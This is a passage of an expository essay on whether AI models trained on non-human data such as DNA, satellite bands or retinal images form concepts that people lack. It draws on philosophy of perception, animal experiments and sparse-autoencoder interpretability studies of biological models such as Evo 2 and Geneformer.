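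A follower of Hume could reply that "neutrino" is a complex idea, built from ideas such as particle, energy and motion that people first acquired by seeing and touching ordinary objects. This reply may well be right, and it saves the copy principle for simple ideas, but not premise 4, which rules out any concept of an unperceived difference, however it is formed. Every human concept may depend on some sense without depending on a sense for the property it is about.

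The question for models trained on unfamiliar data is then whether people can connect a model's grouping to things they already understand. This is easier when the grouping has known causes and effects, and would be much harder if it predicted nothing else that people can measure.

### What eye doctors overlooked

People can also have the necessary sense and still lack the grouping. Eye doctors had examined photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, for decades without knowing that the photographs contain information about a patient's sex. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a neural network could predict sex from them with an AUC of 0.97. This means that if we pick one man's photograph and one woman's at random, the network gives the man's the higher "male" score 97% of the time.

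*Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that nobody had yet replicated the result. Korot and colleagues largely replicated it in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021). Their network learned from 84,743 photographs and reached an AUC of 0.93 on others from the same collection. Its accuracy fell from 86.5% on that collection to 78.6% on 252 photographs from an eye hospital, so the signal is not confined to one collection, although part of the network's success may depend on features specific to the first.

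In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tried to find out how photographs of male and female eyes differ and whether people can learn to see the difference. They trained a network on 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes and looked at which regions most affected its answers. They also used a program to alter photographs so that the network responded as strongly as possible. The "male" versions gained thick, tube-like structures that resembled blood vessels, and the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, became more prominent.

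The researchers used these pictures only to come up with hypotheses. They wrote down 14 and tested them on 100 photographs that the network had not seen. Nine differences were statistically significant, and five of those were replicated in another 400 photographs. In male eyes, the vessels had a greater total length, more branches and more branching points. They also covered more of the upper quadrant on the side towards the temple, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

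Delavari and colleagues then tested 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. In each trial, participants saw a man's and a woman's retina and had to choose the man's. At first the ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time and the others 52.0%, and neither result differed from guessing. Participants then trained for about 15 minutes, with a short presentation on the new features and 50 practice trials with feedback. In a second test without feedback, the ophthalmologists improved significantly, by about 2.6 standard deviations.

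The ophthalmologists could already see vessels and dark areas before those 15 minutes, and lacked only a reason to group the photographs by them. Seeing these features was therefore not enough for them to group the photographs that way, just as seeing the whole chessboard did not give the grandmasters AlphaZero's concepts.

It is less certain that people have learned the same cue that the best networks use. Delavari and colleagues' network reached an AUC of only 0.66 to 0.73, well below Poplin's. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Yamashita and colleagues got 77.9% accuracy from a formula that combined human-assessed features, including the angle of an artery and the colour beside the optic disc. Delavari and colleagues object that this study tested about 40 measurements on the same data without correcting for false positives. Some of the signal that the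 best networks use may therefore still be unidentified.

The network doesn't clearly have the concept either. It can sort new photographs, which meets the first condition, but these experiments don't show that it can combine "male" with another idea or apply it when no photograph is present. The people who supplied that label already had the concept, and the discovery was a new connection between it and the retina.

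### A scheme that nobody could translate

The examples so far involve single concepts that people had or could learn. A model might instead have a whole system of concepts with no human counterpart. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1973) that we cannot make sense of this idea.

Davidson identifies a conceptual scheme with a set of languages that people can translate into one another. A completely different scheme would then be a language that we could not translate at all, and we would need some other reason for calling it a language. A common suggestion is that a scheme organises the world or our experience. Davidson replies that we can organise only something with parts. We can arrange the shoes and shirts in a closet, but we would not know how to organise the closet itself while leaving its contents alone. To say what a foreign scheme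 organises, we have to pick out the parts with our own concepts.

Another suggestion is that a scheme fits the evidence. Davidson answers that a theory which fits all possible evidence is true, so a foreign scheme would be largely true but untranslatable. However, we understand truth in another language through translation. On the logician Alfred Tarski's account, a theory of truth for German has to imply statements such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", where "snow is white" translates the German sentence. If Davidson is right that we have no grasp of truth apart from translation, we can't understand what "true but untranslatable" would mean.

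Intermediaries would not help. Suppose we could translate Saturnian, and Saturnians told us they could translate Plutonian, which we could not. We would have to ask how we knew they were translating, and whether we had understood them correctly. We would face the same doubt if we used one AI model to explain another's concepts.

Davidson then turns to partial failures. If a friend with good eyesight looks at a ketch and calls it a yawl, a similar sailing boat, we may decide that he sees the boat well but uses the word differently. We can decide this only by assuming that we agree with him about most other things. Davidson concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that others had concepts radically different from ours.

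Davidson accepts that one language may have a predicate with no match in another, and that we can identify the gap because we can translate what surrounds it. His argument therefore allows for a model with a few untranslatable features among many familiar ones. He also ties concepts to language, and a model of DNA produces no sentences that anyone could interpret as its beliefs. Such a model could still have concepts on the definition used here, which does not require language.

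In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel objected that views like Davidson's make the world depend on human minds. *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* states the thesis Nagel opposed: necessarily, if something exists, then someone with mental capacities like ours could conceive that it exists. Nagel asks us to consider people whose mental age never rises above nine. They could not understand the general theory of relativity, but it would still describe their world. If one of them wondered whether there were truths none of them could ever grasp, the answer would be yes. We may be in the same position relative to more capable beings.

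Nagel's reply is convincing that there could be concepts we cannot grasp, but weaker on whether we could know that a particular being has them. We can tell what the nine-year-olds are missing only because we understand relativity ourselves. If adults gave them a navigation device that worked better than anything they could build, they would still have reason to think that its makers knew something they did not. But they could not rule out that someone might one day explain it to them, just as we cannot rule out that someone might explain AlphaGo's surprising move to us. The nine-year-olds also share most of our concepts, so the example shows that there could be isolated ungraspable concepts, but not that a wholly foreign scheme is possible.

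### Concepts that may need the sense

Sensory access is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for many concepts, but some, most clearly concepts of experiences themselves, may depend on it. If Mary gains a concept when she first sees red, it is a concept of how red looks, and she may have had no other way to get it. Similarly, people might lack a concept of what echolocation is like, however much they learned about bats. An AI model's groupings do not establish whether it has any experiences for such a concept to be about.

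Recognising something without aids also requires the sense. A blind person can sort shirts by colour with a device that reads colours aloud, but not without it. If picking out red things by sight is part of having the concept of red, then blind people lack part of that concept. By the same standard, physicists would lack part of the concept of ultraviolet, because they cannot see it. The definition used here does not require the ability to recognise things unaided.

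Fine detail is a less obvious exception. In the animal study, blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people consistently judged bears to be larger than cows. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025) likewise found that blind and sighted people share substantial knowledge but differ in the details, especially for animals. Any one of these details can be stated in a few words, but sight supplies thousands at once, and people rarely mention most of them.

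The same could happen with a model that receives hundreds of wavelength bands. People might understand any one of its distinctions after somebody had found and explained it, as they did with the vegetation index. But they might never learn the full set of similarities the model uses to rank thousands of materials, because nobody would have time to explain them all.

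## Perception as action, and models that only receive data

A blind person who has never perceived colour still walks about, handles fruit and asks questions. A model learning from a fixed dataset receives one example after another and cannot turn an object over or move closer to it. Two well-known theories of perception imply that this inability to act separates the model from an animal more deeply than any difference between their sensors.

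### How input changes with movement

O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, argue that seeing is a way of exploring the world rather than producing an inner picture of it. When a person moves, her sensory input changes according to rules, which they call sensorimotor contingencies. Some of these rules depend on the sense organ. The image on her retina expands when she walks forward and goes blank when she blinks. Blinking doesn't affect what she hears, but turning her head changes how much earlier a sound reaches one ear than the other. Other rules depend on the object. A round coin, for example, produces an elliptical image when it tilts. On this account, a person perceives when she is using her practical mastery of both kinds of rule.

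O'Regan and Noë compare the brain to a team of engineers steering an underwater vessel after a sea monster has mixed up its cables. The engineers no longer know what the lights on the control panel mean, but they can press each lever and watch which lights change. With only a recording of the lights, they could learn which ones tend to flash together, but would struggle to tell a camera on the hull from a sensor on a robot arm.

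Some rules hold whatever the sensor is like. Suppose an eye moves its gaze along a very long straight line. Every receptor that was on the line stays on it, so the input does not change. If $x$ is the line as it lies relative to the eye and $m$ is the movement, then $m(x) = x$, and therefore

$$h(m(x)) = h(x)$$

for any sensor function $h$. O'Regan and Noë point out that this would be true even if someone had scrambled the optic nerve. Two animals with very different receptors could therefore learn what is special about straight lines in the same way. This is a reason to expect unfamiliar senses to lead to some familiar concepts, provided that the animal can move.

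The theory can apply to machines. One of O'Regan and Noë's examples is a missile guidance system that tracks an aircraft by adjusting to how the target's image shifts when the missile turns. They say such a system has mastery of the rules for tracking aircraft. If a fault prevents it from using the image properly, it loses that mastery, even though the camera still works. To be visually aware, a creature or machine must also use its mastery in thought and planning. A driver deep in conversation, for example, may safely follow a red car without being aware that it is red.

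A model trained on still images is more like the faulty missile than the working one. It may have learned that leaves that are dark in red light are usually bright in the near infrared, but it has never tilted a leaf and measured how its brightness in each band changes. On the sensorimotor account, the model has learned correlations but does not perceive the leaves.

### Invariants and affordances

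The American psychologist James Gibson also thought of perception as something an animal does, but he was more interested in what there is to perceive. He used the word "affordance" for a possibility for action that the surroundings offer an animal. A level, rigid surface offers support, but only to animals of a suitable weight. The surface of a pond supports a water strider but not a dog. In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, Gibson proposed what he called a radical hypothesis, that an animal that perceives the layout of surfaces already perceives their affordances.

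This requires the light reaching the eye to carry information about affordances. Gibson looked for it in invariants, which are relations that stay the same while the image changes. For example, a post of height $H$ stands on flat ground at a distance $d$ from someone whose eyes are at height $e$. The horizon crosses the post at eye height. In the image, the whole post has a size of about $H/d$, and the part below the horizon about $e/d$. Their ratio does not depend on the distance:

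$$\frac{H/d}{e/d} = \frac{H}{e}$$

If the post is 3 metres tall and the person's eyes are 1.5 metres above the ground, the ratio is 2, whether she stands 10 metres away or 20. For a cat with its eyes at 25 centimetres, it is 12. The ratio therefore measures the post's height relative to the perceiver's own body, which is what an animal needs to know before it climbs or jumps. William Warren found in 1984 that people judge stairs relative to their own bodies. Tall and short people both considered a step too high to climb without their hands once it exceeded about 0.88 of their leg length.

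*Gibson's Ecological View of Psychology* says the search for invariants has helped computer vision, but questions whether perception is a passive pickup of information. The criticism is fair if it is aimed at Gibson's claim that the brain doesn't have to compute anything. But Gibson did not think perceivers are passive. In an unpublished manuscript, *“Information” in Visual Theory*, he describes a sense as an active system that extracts information from stimulation, not merely a channel from receptors to the brain.

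A network can find Gibson's ratio in photographs because each photograph contains it. The eye height in the formula is that of the person who held the camera, so a model trained on people's photographs may learn relations scaled to human bodies without having a body itself. The scale of satellite images does not depend on human height.

On Gibson's account, then, such a model may pick up real invariants, but its groupings lack the relevance that an animal's have. Suppose a network fills in missing pixels, and a venomous snake occupies one pixel in a thousand. If the network's error on the snake is ten times its error elsewhere, its average error rises by less than 1%:

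$$0.999 \times 1 + 0.001 \times 10 = 1.009$$

Separating the snake from the leaves around it barely improves the network's score, whereas a mouse that failed to do so might die.

### The kittens in the carousel

Richard Held and Alan Hein ran the best-known experiment on whether perception requires action, described in *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963). They raised kittens in the dark for their first 8 to 12 weeks, then put them in pairs in a lit, striped drum for three hours a day. One kitten wore a harness and could walk around. The other sat in a small gondola, which bars and chains moved and turned in step with the first kitten. The two kittens therefore saw much the same things, but only the first controlled what it saw by walking.

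Held and Hein tested both kittens in each pair once the active one had learned to stretch out its paws when lowered towards a table. In one test, a kitten stood on a board above a sheet of glass, with a surface just below the glass on one side and a deep drop on the other. The active kittens stepped down on the shallow side every time. The passive kittens chose the deep side about as often as the shallow one, and did not stretch out their paws or blink at approaching objects as the active ones did. Their pupils reacted normally to light and they could follow a moving object with their eyes, so they weren't blind. After two days of moving freely in a lit room, the passive kittens passed the tests.

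The experiment shows that the passive kittens had not learned to guide their movements by sight. It is weaker evidence that they could not see depth, because every test required a response, and a kitten might see a drop without connecting it to where it puts its feet. Richard Walk and colleagues suggested instead that the passive kittens had stopped paying attention. They reported that dark-reared kittens that could not walk around, but had something interesting to watch, learned to avoid the deep side.

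Hein, Held and Gower had already ruled out some simpler explanations in 1970, such as a general fear or weakness in the passive animals. They let each kitten walk with one eye covered and carried it with the other covered. The kittens could then guide themselves with the eye they had used while walking but not with the other. A kitten might still learn less while being carried because it pays less attention, so this does not fully answer Walk. The order in which skills develop also suggests that movement matters. Hein reports that kittens cannot learn to reach for things by sight until they can walk by sight.

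The comparison with models is also imperfect because the passive kitten could move its head and legs. Its leg movements had no consistent effect on what it saw, and it may have learned that they did not matter. A model trained on a fixed dataset makes no movements during training, so it has no opportunity to learn this.

### Perceiving without moving

People with complete paralysis can still see and hear, which seems to refute any theory that perception requires movement. In 1947, the anaesthetist Scott Smith had colleagues paralyse him completely with a form of curare. He stayed conscious and afterwards described what had happened around him.

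O'Regan and Noë's account can accommodate this case because it requires a perceiver to be ready for the changes that movement would bring, but not to actually move. They borrow Donald MacKay's example of someone holding a bottle in a still hand. Her skin receives very little stimulation, but she feels a whole bottle because her brain is prepared for what would happen if she slid her hand up to the neck or down to the label. Smith had spent a lifetime learning how movement changes sensation before he took the drug.

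The harder cases are people who could never make the relevant movements. In 1997, Gilchrist, Brown and Findlay described a woman who had never been able to move her eyes. She read well by making quick head movements that resembled other people's eye movements. Her case supports the sensorimotor account, since she had found a substitute. In 2002, however, Rivière and Lécuyer reported that young children who had never walked because of spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that severely weakens the muscles, did as well as healthy children at searching for hidden objects. These children could move their eyes and, to some extent, their hands, so the result refutes only the view that spatial understanding requires walking. The stronger claim, that it requires some kind of movement, is hard to test because a person who had never made any movement would have no way to answer.

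### Learning about causes from recordings

Two lamps, A and B, are always both on or both off. Lamp A might switch on B, B might switch on A, or a hidden switch might control both. All three arrangements produce the same observations, so a learner that only watches can't tell them apart. If the learner turns A on by hand and B stays dark, it can rule out the arrangement where A switches on B.

But someone else can do the experiment. A passive viewer gets the same information from a recording of a hand turning on A and B staying dark, as long as the viewer can tell that the hand intervened. Much of the data that models learn from records the results of someone's actions, as when people walk through rooms with cameras, or biologists disable genes and record what happens to the cells. But the model can't choose the next experiment.

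Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested how much a network could learn about objects by watching. Their network, V-JEPA, had trained on videos with parts hidden. It did not predict the missing pixels but an embedding of the missing part. The researchers then showed it pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible. In an impossible clip, a ball might roll behind a screen and be gone when the screen came down. They measured the network's "surprise" as the distance between the embedding $\hat{z}$ it predicted and the embedding $z$ of what happened next:

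$$\text{surprise} = \lVert \hat{z} - z \rVert$$

On one set of clips, the network's prediction error was higher for the impossible clip in 98% of pairs. On two other sets, this was true in 66% and 62% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The network did well on tests of whether objects continue to exist out of sight, and poorly on some tests of gravity, solidity and collisions. Models that predicted pixels were close to chance. On *IntPhys 2*, a harder test released later the same year, most models were near chance in more complex scenes, which people judged almost perfectly.

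These results count against the claim that a passive learner acquires only surface correlations. The network predicts that a hidden ball is still there even though the current image does not show it, which comes close to meeting the third condition for having a concept. The results do not show that the network perceives in O'Regan and Noë's sense, because it had no way to change the video.

In a follow-up, Assran and colleagues (2025) trained a larger version, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video. They then added fewer than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm, along with the arm's movements, and the model learned to predict how each movement would change the image. It could then plan how an arm should pick up objects and put them down in two laboratories that did not appear in the recordings. People had steered the robot in the recordings, so the model learned sensorimotor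 rules from someone else's actions, but it used those rules itself once it controlled an arm. O'Regan and Noë grant a missile a kind of mastery of such rules, and it would be hard to deny the model the same.

Lampinen and colleagues had shown something similar for causes in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023). They trained agents to imitate recordings of an expert who first experimented with several variables and then used the results to reach a goal. In the test, the agents discovered by experimenting that one variable influenced another, though it had never done so in training. They had learned from recordings how to experiment, but they had to act to discover the new link. A network that only fills in missing wavelength bands cannot experiment in this way.

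### Whether a robot has an umwelt

Giving a model an arm also adds action, the missing half of Uexküll's functional circle. Emmeche (2001), in *Does a robot have an Umwelt?*, sets out the argument that an umwelt needs only the right circular relation between sensors and motors. Simple robots have this relation, as simple animals do, so by this argument they have an umwelt.

Emmeche rejects the first premise. The governor of a steam engine also forms a circle, because the engine's speed changes the supply of steam, which changes the speed. By the same argument, the governor would have an umwelt. For Emmeche, an umwelt is a world that a subject experiences, and the circle matters only because it belongs to such a subject. We infer that a dog has experiences partly because it resembles us and partly because its brain and ours share an evolutionary origin. Neither reason applies to a robot, however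 well it behaves. A robot might still have experiences, but its behaviour isn't sufficient evidence for them.

Ziemke and Sharkey (2001), in *A stroll through the worlds of robots and animals*, put more weight on what the animal has at stake. They discuss a robot that moves towards the calling song of a male cricket, as a female cricket does. The female does this to mate, but it makes no difference to the robot whether it arrives. They accept that robots that learn differ from the machines Uexküll had in mind, because their history affects how they respond and their designers often cannot interpret their internal signals. But they argue that a robot has no needs of its own, and that only a designer or observer can judge whether it has succeeded.

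More recent writers often use "umwelt" without this requirement. Bosch and colleagues treat a network's architecture, data and objective as the counterparts of an animal's body and habitat. The Transmitter's *When do neural representations give rise to mental representations?* stays closer to Uexküll and describes the umwelt as a map of the things an animal can detect and cares about. According to the article, the animal's levels of processing and memory also limit what it can think about.

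Tessa Leach, whose work Murdeshwar discusses in an essay on Emmeche, uses the word "umwelt" most loosely. For Leach, an umwelt is the impression the environment makes on an object, so a wheeled robot's umwelt includes the floor under its wheels even if it has no sensor for floors. A tick would likewise experience the stone that knocks her off her branch. But Uexküll introduced the word to separate the few things that serve the tick as marks from the many that merely affect her. If an object's umwelt includes everything that affects it, the word no longer helps explain why a tick, or a model, groups things as it does.

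### Objectives and needs

A training objective does part of what a need does for an animal. Ticks that ignored butyric acid left fewer offspring, and a network that ignores a useful difference gets a worse score and has its weights changed. In both cases, a process outside the individual selects which differences it responds to. Ziemke and Sharkey's objection that a robot's success is external to it therefore seems hasty, because the tick did not choose reproductive success as its standard either.

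However, needs also affect an animal's behavior throughout its life. The same food attracts an animal when it is hungry but not when it is full. Most models compute their objective only during training. Their weights then stay fixed, and a wrong prediction neither harms a DNA model nor makes it more likely to try again.

Engineers can build something closer to hunger. Around 1950, the neurophysiologist Grey Walter made two small electric "tortoises". According to Ziemke and Sharkey, a bright light repelled them except when their batteries were low. Then it attracted them to their hutch, where they recharged, which removed the condition that had made the light attractive. The tortoises needed electricity in a limited sense, since they stopped working without it. But they didn't make or repair their own parts, which Ziemke and Sharkey consider the crucial difference between machines and organisms.

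Another difference is how easily someone can change the standard. Ziemke and Sharkey describe a simulation by Cangelosi and Parisi in which agents had to find edible mushrooms and avoid poisonous ones. After 1,000 generations of artificial evolution, the agents had developed simple signals to tell one another which was which. If the programmers had swapped the values of the two kinds of mushroom, agents of the same design would have evolved the opposite behaviour. A death cap poisons a person because of how her liver works, which nobody can change by editing a score.

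An objective can therefore explain which groupings a model forms, as a need does for an animal, but it does not make those groupings matter to the model. A model trained on a fixed dataset also cannot act on its surroundings, so it has no umwelt in Uexküll's sense. Calling its sensors, data and objective its umwelt can still be useful shorthand for what determines the differences it represents. A robot that kept itself running over a long period, and whose groupings changed with its own condition, would be a much better candidate for having an umwelt.

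### Features without percepts

A model's passivity doesn't affect the first three steps of the argument from different senses to different concepts, since a network that receives infrared bands can represent infrared differences whether or not it moves. But it may undermine the last step, which attributes concepts to the model. Someone who thinks that concepts must develop from percepts, and percepts from action, will say that a DNA model has no concepts, however unusual its features are.

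The definition used here does not require movement, so a passive model can in principle meet all three conditions, and the hidden-ball tests suggest that some video models partly do. But passivity makes it harder for a model to separate a thing from the circumstances in which it usually appears. For example, many satellites pass over a given place at about the same time of day on each visit. In images from a morning pass over the northern hemisphere, north-west slopes are often in shadow, and a model might group shaded forest with wet ground because both are dark. An animal could come back in the afternoon, when the light is different, but the model can correct the grouping only if somebody adds afternoon images to its data. Some of the model's strangest features may therefore come from data that show places under only one set of conditions.

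## What models of genomes, proteins and cells represent

Humans can't sense the order of the bases in DNA, so they can't perceive any of the groupings of sequences that a DNA model forms. To find out whether some of these groupings are also unnamed, researchers have to separate the model's activity into components and compare them with known biology. They have done this in some detail for Evo 2, a large DNA model from the non-profit Arc Institute.

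Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained Evo 2 to predict the next letter of a DNA sequence from up to a million letters before it (*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*). The larger version was trained on 9.3 trillion letters and the smaller on 2.4 trillion. The DNA came from bacteria, plants, animals and many other organisms, and from viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers left out viruses that infect plants and animals, and Evo 2 predicts their sequences poorly.

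### Taking layer 26 apart

Brixi and colleagues worked with Goodfire, a company that studies the internal activity of AI models, to fit a sparse autoencoder to layer 26 of Evo 2, the smaller version of which has 32 layers. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* explains that the team tried several layers and chose this one because it had the most interesting biological features on a first inspection.

The team ran a billion letters of DNA through the model, half from eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) and half from prokaryotes (bacteria and archaea). At each letter, layer 26 produces a list $x$ of 4,096 numbers, which the autoencoder turns into a list $f$ of 32,768, according to *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026). A second set of weights then rebuilds the original list:

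$$f = \mathrm{TopK}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The autoencoders described earlier used a penalty to keep most features at zero, but this one uses a limit. The program processes the letters in batches, keeps only the largest feature values in each batch and sets the rest to zero. If the limit is an average of two features per letter, a batch of three letters keeps six values. One letter might keep four, another two and the third none, so the autoencoder can use more features where the sequence needs a longer description.

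To match features with known biology, the researchers started from a concept such as "coding region", a stretch of DNA that specifies a protein. They looked for features that were more active in sequences containing such regions than in other sequences. A common measure of such a match is the F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of the feature's active letters that lie in annotated regions, with recall $R$, the share of annotated letters at which the feature is active:

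$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose biologists have marked 1,000 letters of a sequence as coding, and a feature is active at 900 letters, 720 of which are marked. Its precision is 720/900, or 0.80, and its recall is 720/1,000, or 0.72, which gives an F1 of 0.76. A feature that was active everywhere would have perfect recall but poor precision.

Researchers also have to decide how high a feature's activity must be to count as active. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025), which applied the method to a smaller DNA model, used a threshold of 0.15. A different threshold would change a feature's F1.

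### Coding regions, helices and viral insertions

In the gut bacterium *E. coli*, the team found features for coding regions, the stretches between genes, and genes that produce two types of working RNA. Other features were active where the DNA codes for part of a protein that folds into a spiral (an alpha helix) or a flat sheet. Evo 2 never received a protein structure, so it must have learned these features from traces that folding leaves in the DNA.

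Human genes contain stretches called introns, which the cell cuts out before it makes a protein, and exons, which it keeps. One feature was active in introns, another at the first few letters of an exon and a third at an exon's last letter. The feature for human coding regions was also active in bacterial genes, although bacteria and people are very distantly related. The features also marked exons and introns in the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data. That test was fairly easy, because the training data almost certainly included the genome of an elephant, a close relative of the mammoth.

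Evo 2 learned about exons partly from DNA that had been selected and edited using existing gene annotations. Brixi and colleagues included extra DNA from around known genes in the training data. In part of the data, they kept only each gene's exons, with 32 letters on either side, and joined the pieces with a special symbol. The symbol's position therefore depended on where biologists had already placed the exon boundaries. The model may well have found the boundaries without this help, but its exon features are weaker evidence of independent discovery than the description "trained without labels" suggests.

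The feature for viral insertions was active on DNA that viruses had inserted into the genomes of many bacteria. It was also active on the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store between repeated sequences in a CRISPR array and use to recognise the virus later. The feature stayed active when the researchers scrambled the letters of these stored pieces. They conclude that Evo 2 associates the stored pieces with viruses and has not simply memorised viral sequences.

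But a scrambled piece comes from no virus, so the feature apparently responds to where the letters are as well as what they are. "DNA in a place where viral DNA usually is" would describe it better than "viral DNA". The electric fish that responds to a capacitor much as it does to a larva presents the same problem. In both cases, a familiar label fits the natural examples, and an artificial one shows what else the grouping includes. The journal version, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), claims only that the model "learns representations associated with biological features", which describes this evidence fairly.

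### A structure like the tree of life

Evo 2 also seems to represent how closely species are related. Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025) reports that species lie on a curved surface in the model's internal space, and that distances along the surface reflect distances on the evolutionary tree. These distances follow the curve, as a ship's route follows the surface of the Earth, rather than a straight line between points.

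Nobody perceives evolutionary relatedness in DNA, but biologists have long had a name for it and methods to calculate it. In the later part of training, Brixi and colleagues also inserted a tag into the prokaryotic genomes about every 131,000 letters, giving the organism's place in the standard classification from domain down to species. Evo 2 never had to predict the tags, but it could use them to predict the DNA that followed, so training rewarded it for connecting sequences with human taxonomy.

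Related species also tend to share cruder properties, such as the proportion of G and C in their DNA, so a model that recorded only those proportions would still place many relatives close together. To show that Evo 2 represents more than these proportions, researchers would have to compare its map of species with one based on simple letter counts, preferably using a copy of the model that had never received the tags.

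*Sequence Modeling Is Not Evolutionary Reasoning* reports that existing protein models predict hidden parts of a sequence well but consistently fail to recover evolutionary trees on a new benchmark. This does not contradict Goodfire's result, because those models process proteins rather than whole genomes. But it makes it less likely that learning to predict sequences automatically produces a representation of the evolutionary tree.

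### Two directions of matching

Researchers have compiled longer catalogues of familiar features for protein models. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. The first, from InterPLM, a study of the protein model ESM-2, identified thousands of features that correspond to things like binding sites and structural motifs. The second accompanies ESMC, a larger protein model released in January 2026, and lists 16,384 features, each with a description written by GPT-5. Of these, 3,096 represent structural motifs, 2,984 represent sites where other molecules bind and 1,431 represent stretches with no fixed shape.

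This catalogue names every ESMC feature, but that is weak evidence that every feature is familiar. A language model asked what a set of proteins has in common will usually give an answer, whether or not it is right.

Hu and colleagues do provide good evidence that the features carry real information. They left out one subclass of enzymes at a time, trained a classifier on the others and used it to predict which of seven broad classes the missing enzymes belonged to. The classifier was right 47.7% of the time with the ESMC features, compared with 26.6% for a method based on short pieces of sequence and 14.3% for guessing. However, it used only the values of the features, so its success doesn't show that GPT-5's descriptions of them are accurate.

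*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* started with 55 kinds of biological annotation in the human genome and benchmarked the DNA model Evo 2 on them. Autoencoder features matched the annotations better than the model's raw embeddings did in 42 cases, and 26 of these had an F1 above 0.7. *Decode-gLM* found more than 100 known functional annotations among the features of another DNA model, Nucleotide Transformer.

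These results show that many human concepts have a counterpart in the model, but not how many of the model's features match a human concept. Even if each of the 55 annotations matched a different feature, an autoencoder the size of the one for layer 26 would have more than 32,700 features left over.

### The features that match nothing

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) did count the leftover features in Geneformer, a different kind of model. Geneformer was trained on about 30 million cells and receives each cell as a list of its genes, ranked by how active they are. Kendiukhov fitted an autoencoder with 4,608 features to each of the model's 18 layers, using the model's internal activity as it processed 2,000 cells from a single leukaemia cell line. Across all layers, 82,525 features were live, meaning they were active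 at least once in a sample held back from training.

For each live feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes with the highest activity and checked whether they overlapped with gene groups from five biological databases more than expected by chance. Suppose a database lists 200 genes involved in cell division, out of 20,000 genes in all. Twenty genes picked at random would include 0.2 of them on average. If a feature's top 20 included five, chance would be a poor explanation, because a random pick would include five or more less than once in 700,000 draws.

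By this test, 43,241 features, or 52.4%, had at least one significant annotation. The share ranged from 45.4% to 58.6% across layers. The same procedure on scGPT, another model of single cells, annotated only 31.0% of 24,527 features.

A feature can have a significant annotation without anyone understanding it. One Geneformer feature was labelled "B cell activation", although the leukaemia cells used to fit the autoencoder are not B cells. Its top genes include *JAK1*, which many cell types use for signalling. The label is based on an overlap between two lists of genes, and another description might fit the feature better.

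The other 39,284 features had no significant annotation, but this is not a count of unknown concepts, because the number depends on the size Kendiukhov chose for the autoencoders and adds up features from 18 layers. In the layers compared, nearly every feature had a strong statistical connection to some feature in another layer, so the atlas may count much the same grouping several times.

Some of the unannotated features are probably noise. The autoencoder has to use 32 active features to describe each gene in each cell. If 20 would be enough, the other 12 may fit chance patterns in the sample. Comparing separate training runs, as Delisle and Tan did, would help identify such features.

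Other features may be fragments or mixtures of biological signals. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, warn that one autoencoder feature often captures part of a signal, or several signals merged together. Suppose a feature's top 20 genes come from ten different processes, two from each. If each process has 200 genes, a random set of 20 genes would include two or more from a given process about once in 60 draws. That is far too often to be significant when a researcher tests thousands of gene groups, so the feature would get no annotation, even though all 20 genes have well-known functions.

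The databases also have gaps. Kendiukhov found that a few of the unannotated features formed their own clusters, which included genes for the proteins of the ribosome, where cells make proteins. Biologists know those genes well, so the test had missed familiar biology. Evo 2's viral feature is a clearer example, because it was active in some regions that a standard program had not marked as viral but that contained genes typical of viral insertions. A list of genes also doesn't suit some groupings. If a feature responded to a gene only when the gene was unusually active for that type of cell, its top 20 genes might have nothing else in common.

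A feature can also track something real but of no biological interest. Nagai and colleagues explain that most variation in the human genome is background, which swamps the sparse signals that control genes. When a model has to predict every letter, much of its training therefore goes toward predicting the background. In cell measurements, a feature could similarly track differences between laboratories or batches.

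Even with these caveats, some of the features may reflect biology that nobody has described. Kendiukhov looked for signs of this by checking which unannotated features were active together with annotated ones. In the four layers tested, 95% to 98.5% of the unannotated features were. But almost all the features in each layer fell into just 6 to 12 groups, so a feature of pure noise would probably also have shared a group with annotated ones. Kendiukhov acknowledges this and claims only that most of the features are not random noise, but even that seems a little strong for the evidence.

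Kendiukhov tested Geneformer with data from cells in which researchers had reduced the activity of one gene at a time. Of 100 such changes, 92 altered at least one of the model's features. Forty-eight of the genes control other genes, but the altered features matched the known targets of only three of them. The database of known targets is incomplete, so the true number may be higher. Still, Geneformer seems to group genes that tend to be active together, without representing which gene controls which. Like the learner that could only watch two lamps, it had learned from observations in which several causes would look the same.

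### How annotations hide unfamiliar features

Researchers' methods also make familiar features easier to find. Goodfire chose layer 26 because its features looked biologically interesting, a judgement that depends on what people already know about biology. The search for features then started from known concepts. Kendiukhov switched off 50 features in Geneformer to test whether its predictions changed, and all 50 had rich annotations. For 30 of them, the effect on genes that matched the annotation was more than twice the effect on other genes. This is good evidence that the model uses those features, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the unannotated ones.

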